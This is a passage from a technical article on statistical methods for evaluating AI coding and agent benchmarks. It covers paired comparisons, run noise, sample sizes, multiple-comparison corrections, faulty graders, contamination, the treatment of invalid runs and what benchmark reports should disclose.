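How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the two agents' per-item pass rates. Miller gives the relation:

SE_d = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

If the agents tend to pass and fail the same items, ρ is positive and the last term reduces the standard error. With equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 makes the difference exactly as precise as either score alone. For the 5.0-point difference on EpiBench, the interval would be:

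| Correlation | Margin | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | ±12.1 points | −7.0 to 17.1 |
| 0.5 | ±8.5 | −3.5 to 13.6 |
| 0.7 | ±6.6 | −1.6 to 11.6 |
| 0.85 | ±4.7 | 0.3 to 9.7 |

The difference is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.83. The published tables show how many problems each agent passed once, twice or three times, but not which ones, so readers can't calculate the correlation from them. Miller recommends that evaluators publish each difference with its standard error and the correlation. Publishing every agent's pass rate on every item would be even better, because readers could then compare any two agents themselves.

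When each agent has only one run per item, every difference is −1, 0 or 1. The usual test is then McNemar's, which uses only the items on which the agents disagree and checks whether one agent succeeds on more of them than chance would explain. On a large benchmark, it gives nearly the same answer as the t interval.

### Paired bootstraps

A bootstrap can replace the t interval as long as both agents' scores come from the same resampled items. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) used this method to study what happens when software deletes old parts of a coding agent's context to save money. They resampled their 100 tasks 10,000 times and, each time, calculated the change from the normal agent to the modified one on the same resampled tasks.

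The interval already includes variation between repeated runs of the modified agent, because each task's result reflects the luck of its run. The paper's warning that the interval leaves this variation out is therefore too pessimistic.

For a difference in mean pass rates, the bootstrap has little advantage over the t interval. It is more useful for quantities without a simple standard error, such as the ratio of two agents' median costs, which Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also report.

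Large differences are easy to establish by any method. In *TerraBench*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19.3 points higher than Qwen3.5-35B on tool use. They resampled 403 earth science tasks 2,000 times and got an interval from 17.2 to 21.4. They take this as confirmation that the benchmark is large enough to separate models, but a difference nine times its margin of error doesn't show that the benchmark can detect smaller ones, such as the 0.1 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same measure.

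### Run noise limits the correlation

Even if two agents find exactly the same items hard, their observed pass rates can't be perfectly correlated, because each agent's runs have their own luck. The correlation between the observed rates is the correlation between the true success probabilities multiplied by

√(r_A × r_B), where r = τ² / (τ² + q/K)

For each agent, r is the share of the variance in its pass rates that comes from real differences between items. With three runs per problem on EpiBench, r is 0.89 for GPT-5.5 in Pi and 0.86 in Codex, so the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed about 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.83, the level needed for significance, would require a correlation of about 0.95 between the true probabilities. That is plausible because both agents use GPT-5.5, but harnesses can matter a great deal, as they did for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified.

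More runs raise this limit, and this is why they help comparisons more than single scores. The variance of the mean difference is

Var(d̄) = (ω² + q_A/K + q_B/K) / n

where ω² is the variance between items of the true difference, θ_A − θ_B. Difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out of ω². The run noise of the two agents doesn't cancel, so it makes up a larger share of what remains. If the true correlation on EpiBench were 0.9, the margins would be:

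| Runs per item | Upper limit on observed correlation | Margin for Pi's score | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | ±9.6 points | ±8.2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | ±8.7 | ±5.6 |
| 10 | 0.96 | ±8.3 | ±4.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | ±8.2 | ±3.6 |

Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the score by 15 percent and the interval for the difference by 56 percent.

### How large is run noise in practice?

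Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that run noise is usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models that score around 50 percent must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis uses neither pairing nor averaging over runs. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

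Another example uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per item, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging each item's results over five successive versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang's online table gives a typical paired standard error of 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, while item noise alone would give only 0.22. Item noise is probably a larger share of the total in most comparisons. Most of the 150 models behind these figures are probably successive versions from training runs, since the public leaderboard has only one answer per item and can't be used to separate the two kinds of noise. Models that similar have nearly the same strengths, so pairing leaves little item noise.

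There are exceptions even among ordinary models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference with one run per item is about the same as that of a single score. If this holds for EpiBench, the margin for the difference between Pi and Codex with three runs per item is about 7.4 points, so the 5.0-point difference could easily be chance. This margin is only a rough guess for two agents that share a model, but it is better than the unpaired margin of 12.1 points.

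### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how small a difference a benchmark is likely to detect. Miller gives this formula for the number of items:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + q_A/K_A + q_B/K_B) / δ²

where δ is the true difference. For the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detection, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, as in the earlier formula for a fixed set of items, which leaves out ω².

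In Miller's first example, the agents have no run noise and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes

7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 items

The second example has 198 items, the same ω² and a q of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the runs per item from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Both examples use an incorrect value of 1/9 for ω². Miller derives it from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between models. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, which is 1/12. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With the correct value, the first example needs 727 items, and the detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The formula is right, and the advice that a new benchmark should have about 1,000 questions is still reasonable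 for differences of around 3 points.

On EpiBench, with a true correlation of 0.9, detecting a 5-point difference with 80 percent probability would take about 570 items with one run each, 260 with three runs, or 160 with ten. Even with unlimited runs, it would take 109 items, slightly more than the benchmark has. If new items are easy to create, adding them is still more efficient than repeating runs, since 570 single runs per agent are fewer than 260 × 3 = 780.

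Many leaderboards use too few items to reliably detect the gaps they display. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough items for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. This is stricter than significance because it requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Among 40 comparisons of small models on four benchmarks, 11 gaps were unresolved, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less. Pairing typically cut the required number of items by slightly more than half. Kotawala attributes an unpaired sample-size formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is for paired comparisons.

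Even with 12,032 items, MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, left four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten unresolved. The correlations between neighbours ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, so a typical value can't replace a measured one.

Related items can also weaken a paired comparison. If a dataset is equally hard for both agents, its difficulty cancels out, but if one agent is especially good with that dataset, that advantage affects many of the item differences. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart. Kotawala calculates that resolving this gap would take 432 independent questions, but 13,621 if the benchmark's 14 subjects are treated as a sample of clusters. The larger figure matters only for claims about new subjects, for which an evaluator can apply the clustered standard error to the item differences instead of the pass rates.

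### Correcting for many comparisons

EpiBench has 16 agents, so there are 120 possible pairs. If all the agents were equally good, about six pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5 percent level. *Holm's correction* limits the chance of even one such false alarm to 5 percent. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

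The following table compares GPT-5.5 in Pi with six other agents on EpiBench. The p-values assume a correlation of 0.7 for every pair.

| Other agent | Difference | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 13.5 points | 0.00007 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 8.2 | 0.015 | 0.0100 | No, stop here |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 7.5 | 0.027 | 0.0125 | No |
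| GPT-5.4, Pi | 6.0 | 0.071 | 0.0167 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, Pi | 6.0 | 0.084 | 0.0250 | No |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 5.0 | 0.13 | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, the first three differences would count as significant. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant. Holm's method is never stricter than the Bonferroni correction, which would use a threshold of 0.0083 for all six differences.

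The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It compares the j-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × j/m, finds the last one below its threshold, and declares that difference and all those before it significant. Here the second threshold is 0.0167 and the third is 0.025, so the first two differences are significant. The procedure is often a good choice for a whole leaderboard, where a few mistakes matter less than missing most of the real differences. Holm's method is safer for a single important decision, such as which agent to deploy.

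The evaluator should choose the comparisons before seeing the scores. The table breaks this rule, since GPT-5.5 in Pi is in every row only because it scored highest.

After a correction for multiple comparisons, scores with partial credit can detect more differences between agents than pass/fail scores. *UserSWE* (2026) tests 11 coding agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user talks to the agent. For each of the 55 pairs, a permutation test randomly flips the signs of the 72 task differences many times and counts how often their mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 17 pairs differed significantly on a graded score, but only five on whether the agent resolved the task. However, the graded score may measure something that users care about less.

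### When the interval includes zero

The forum analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found nearly all neighbouring agents indistinguishable also used a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It covered 26 agents and 52,104 runs. The author weighted tasks equally and resampled whole tasks to compare all 325 pairs of agents. Only 23 percent of the pairs were indistinguishable, so the leaderboard separates strong agents from weak ones but can't establish their exact order.

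The post doesn't state whether the two agents in each comparison were scored on the same resampled tasks. If they weren't, the analysis missed some real differences. This probably matters little for agents with neighbouring ranks near the top, since those ranked 5th to 13th were all within 5 points of one another and the average gap between neighbours was about 0.6 points. Even a paired comparison on 89 tasks would have a margin of about 5 points, assuming EpiBench's variances, a true correlation of 0.9 and five runs per task.

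The author also found that changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 15 points, far more than the gaps between neighbours on the ranked list, and concluded that the harness can matter more than the model. Harnesses clearly matter, but this comparison exaggerates how much, because it sets the difference between the best and worst of four harnesses against gaps that are small by definition.

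The post also mistakenly calls the indistinguishable pairs "statistically equivalent". An interval that includes zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence", as *BudgetBench* (2026) puts it. With a correlation of 0.7, the EpiBench interval would be −1.6 to 11.6 points, which is compatible with no difference between Pi and Codex but also with a large advantage for Pi. To show that two agents are practically equivalent, an evaluator has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, say 2 points, and then find that the whole interval lies between −2 and 2.

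This matters most when someone wants to show that a cheaper agent is just as good. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found no significant loss in 37 of 42 comparisons when they waited two turns before deleting content, and concluded that large deletions can preserve an agent's effectiveness. But with 100 tasks, the smallest losses that reached significance in their study were about six tasks. In 27 of those 37 comparisons, the modified agent solved fewer tasks than the normal one. The 37 results aren't independent, because the comparisons for each agent share a baseline, but a loss of a few tasks in 100 is at least as plausible as no loss.

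## Errors outside the interval, and what a report should disclose

A confidence interval measures only chance error. An error that shifts every run in the same direction hardly changes the spread of the pass rates, so the interval stays about as narrow but is centered on the wrong value. Suppose a faulty grader lowers GPT-5.5's EpiBench score by 5 points. With 106 problems and a standard error of 4.4 points, the 95% interval would contain the true value about 79 percent of the time. With 1,060 similar problems, the interval would be about a third as wide and would contain the true value only 5 percent of the time.

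### Wrong graders

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents passed the task polyglot-c-py in 5 percent of runs. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired its tests for version 2.1, agents passed it in 80 percent. The earlier grader had rejected many valid solutions. The audit led to repairs in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. These repairs raised the average score across agents by about 4 points, 3.4 of which came from five tasks. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking changed little.

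A grader that rejects every solution produces the same zero pass rate as a task the agent can't solve, and more runs won't reveal the difference. Graders can also pass incorrect solutions. On another Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad outputs. The pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent after the repair.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests required details the prompt never mentioned, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

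Readers can't correct for this by dividing a score by 0.7. The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3 percent, more than the share of tasks that work, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, but reviewers chose them as the main fault in only 4 to 9 percent of all tasks. The model may also have guessed some of the unstated requirements or seen the published fixes.

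### Leaked items and selected items

OpenAI also reports contamination in SWE-bench Verified, meaning that models' training data included benchmark material. An agent that has memorised a fix can pass every run, which gives it the same pass rate as an agent that can work the fix out. Answers can also leak during a run. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped sharply once agents could no longer look up the published fixes.

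Selection can bias a score even when every grader works and nothing has leaked. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents benefit from Skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts for a type of work. Across 87 tasks, Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. But the researchers had rejected candidate tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference, and the Skills they chose averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published Skills in general. They acknowledge that this is an optimistic scenario. The gain of 16.6 points is therefore probably larger than a typical user would see, and a confidence interval around it doesn't account for that. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

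### The harness

Workman and colleagues ran the model Opus-4.5 on SpatialBench in three harnesses:

| Harness | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 38.4% | 31.3 to 45.4 |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 40.9 to 55.3 |
| Latch | 61.7% | 55.3 to 68.1 |

The 23.3-point range is more than three times the margin of any of the intervals. Changing the model mattered much less in this case, since Sonnet-4.5 scored 45.1 percent in Claude Code, 3 points below Opus-4.5.

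All three intervals can be correct, because each describes one combination of model and harness. It would be a mistake to read 38.4 percent as the accuracy of Opus-4.5 in general. The Latch result also needs some caution because LatchBio makes both the harness and the benchmark, so the harness may suit these problems better than it would suit another laboratory's. Workman and colleagues kept step and time limits consistent within each harness, but they don't state that the limits were the same across harnesses, so part of the gap could come from different limits. On spatial analysis, Latch scored lower than Claude Code, at 57.4 percent compared with 66.7 percent.

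### Runs that fail for other reasons

Some runs end because a server crashed or the model's provider returned an error. The evaluator has to decide whether to count such a run as a failure, repeat it or exclude it, and this decision can change the score by more than the interval's margin of error.

In EpiBench, Muralidharan and colleagues use the simplest rule and count every output that doesn't pass as a failure. The rule didn't lower any agent's score, because none of the 5,088 outputs was missing or invalid. Buchanan and colleagues had to remove infrastructure failures, roughly 27 percent of the original runs, before analysing why agents fail on Terminal-Bench. If they had counted those runs as failures, an agent that passed 60 percent of its valid runs would have scored about 44 percent.

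Li and colleagues rerun anything that has no score, is out of date or hit a provider's rate limit. They include a timeout only when no completed run is available to replace it, and then count it as a failure. Replacing timeouts is risky because the agent itself often causes them.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, with three runs of each. On easy items, the agent passes 90 percent of runs and gives a wrong answer in the rest. On hard items, it passes 20 percent, gives a wrong answer in 20 percent and times out in 60 percent. The expected score depends on what happens to the timeouts:

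| Treatment of timeouts | Easy items | Hard items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Replace until a run finishes | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Drop, then average the remaining items | 90% | 50% | 72% |
| Drop, then pool the remaining runs | 90% | 50% | 79% |

Replacing timeouts adds 15 points even though the agent is no better. All of the increase comes from the hard items, because only they time out, and half of the runs that finish on those items pass. Dropping the timeouts inflates the score even more, because about a fifth of the hard items lose all three runs and disappear from the average, and pooling gives the remaining hard items less weight. The interval does not reflect this bias. It would be about 55 ± 8.0 points with timeouts counted as failures and 70 ± 6.2 with replacements, so the inflated score also looks more precise.

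Timeouts make up only 2 to 3 percent of the failures in SkillsBench's selected results, compared with more than half on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Replacing timed-out runs with completed ones may have raised the SkillsBench scores, but the difference in timeouts could also come from the benchmarks' different tasks and time limits. The selected results aren't enough to tell, because they don't include the timeouts that were replaced.

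A better rule depends on the cause of the failure. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces runs stopped by an infrastructure or provider fault, but scores runs that timed out or ran out of memory. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, retries a run if setup fails before the agent starts work. Damage the agent does after that counts against it, so it can't get another attempt by breaking its environment. *InfraBench* also grades runs that time out, which is sensible because Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8 percent of graded timeouts passed.

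Reruns need their own rules. *Async-RBench* (2026) allows them only for documented infrastructure faults, keeps the same task and configuration, and never picks the best of several valid attempts. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each rerun beside the run it replaced, which lets others check the decision. *SpecPath* (2026) instead excludes invalid runs and reports how many there were. Exclusion is reasonable when a fault is equally likely on every task. But if outages mostly interrupt long runs, both exclusion and replacement favour short runs, which may be the easier ones.

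Some invalid runs cannot be scored neutrally. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs because it flagged cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures, which gave a score of 59.4 percent. The agent scored 65.6 percent on the other 29 tasks. The lower score is more useful to a customer who needs all 32 kinds of work done, while the higher one is closer to the model's skill at speeding up programs. They published both scores, and other evaluators should do the same whenever the treatment of invalid runs noticeably changes the result.

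Whole items can go missing too. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that scores 70 percent on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on all 500, depending on its results on the other 23.

### What the mean hides about reliability

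Claude Opus 4.8 Max and GPT-5.4 both score 39.0 percent on EpiBench in the Pi harness, but two measures show that they would be useful in different situations. *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, suits work where someone can check the answers and keep a good one. *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed, matters more when an agent works unsupervised.

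An evaluator can estimate both from K runs of an item, of which cᵢ passed, as long as k is no larger than K:

pass@k = 1 − C(K − cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)

pass^k = C(cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. In the first, the fraction is the share of groups in which every run failed. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average. The benchmark's figure is the mean over items:

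```python
from math import comb

k = 2
pass_at  = np.mean([1 - comb(runs - c, k) / comb(runs, k) for c in passes])
pass_hat = np.mean([comb(c, k) / comb(runs, k) for c in passes])
print(pass_at, pass_hat)   # about 0.519 and 0.381 for GPT-5.5 in Pi
```

Milletarì and Kundu show that raising each item's pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k, because chance variation in the pass rate raises the average of its powers. With two passes in three runs, for example, this method gives 4/9 for pass^2, whereas the unbiased estimate is 1/3. Starting from the benchmark's overall score produces much larger errors. GPT-5.5's score of 45.0 percent would give a pass^3 of 9 percent and a pass@3 of 83 percent, but the actual figures are 34 and 55 percent.

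| Agent in Pi | Score | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 38.1% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 39.0% | 43.4% | 46.2% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 49.1% | 51.9% | 28.9% | 21.7% |

Claude solves more problems every time, although GPT-5.4 solves more at least once. These figures also need intervals, and the usual t interval works because each item contributes one number. The difference of 11.3 points in pass^3 has an unpaired margin of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. A paired comparison might determine whether it is.

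A separate consistency score can be misleading because an agent that fails the same tasks every time also counts as consistent. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on a customer-service benchmark by how reproducible their results are. An agent with 80.8 percent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.65, while one with 32.1 percent accuracy has 0.69. By contrast, pass^k counts only repeated success.

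The two measures can also help explain an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. Training raised its mean pass rate by about 9 points, but the difference in pass@5 wasn't statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training probably made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

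Readers can calculate both measures for EpiBench from its counts of items passed at least once (N₁), at least twice (N₂) and all three times (N₃). The same counts also give the interval, without sorting the items into groups first:

μ̂ = (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) / 3n

s² = [(N₁ + 3N₂ + 5N₃)/9 − nμ̂²] / (n − 1)

Publishing these counts takes only three extra columns.

### What to report

A benchmark report should give the following details, most of which fit in a table note:

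- The number of items, n, overall and in each category. It determines the t multiplier and limits how precise a score can be.
- The number of runs per item, K, including any items that had fewer. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the runs are repeats.
- Clusters of items that share a dataset, template or source. If their results are related, the benchmark contains less information than n suggests.
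- The kind of interval, with its formula and confidence level. SkillsBench's interval for GPT-5.5 with Skills in OpenHands is ±5.7 points because it treats 261 runs as independent. If runs of the same task always agreed, it would be almost ±10.
- The estimand, which is the quantity the interval is meant to contain. Readers can't judge a margin without knowing whether it is for these items only or for others like them.
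- The treatment of invalid runs, with the number of crashes, timeouts, reruns and exclusions for each agent. If another reasonable rule would change the score, the report should give that score too.
- The harness version, along with the model version, the benchmark version and the time and memory limits. A change to any of these can move the score.
- Item-level results, with the passes and valid runs for every item. Readers can then recompute the interval, account for clusters and make paired comparisons. If the tasks have to stay secret, anonymous item numbers are enough, provided they are the same for every agent.
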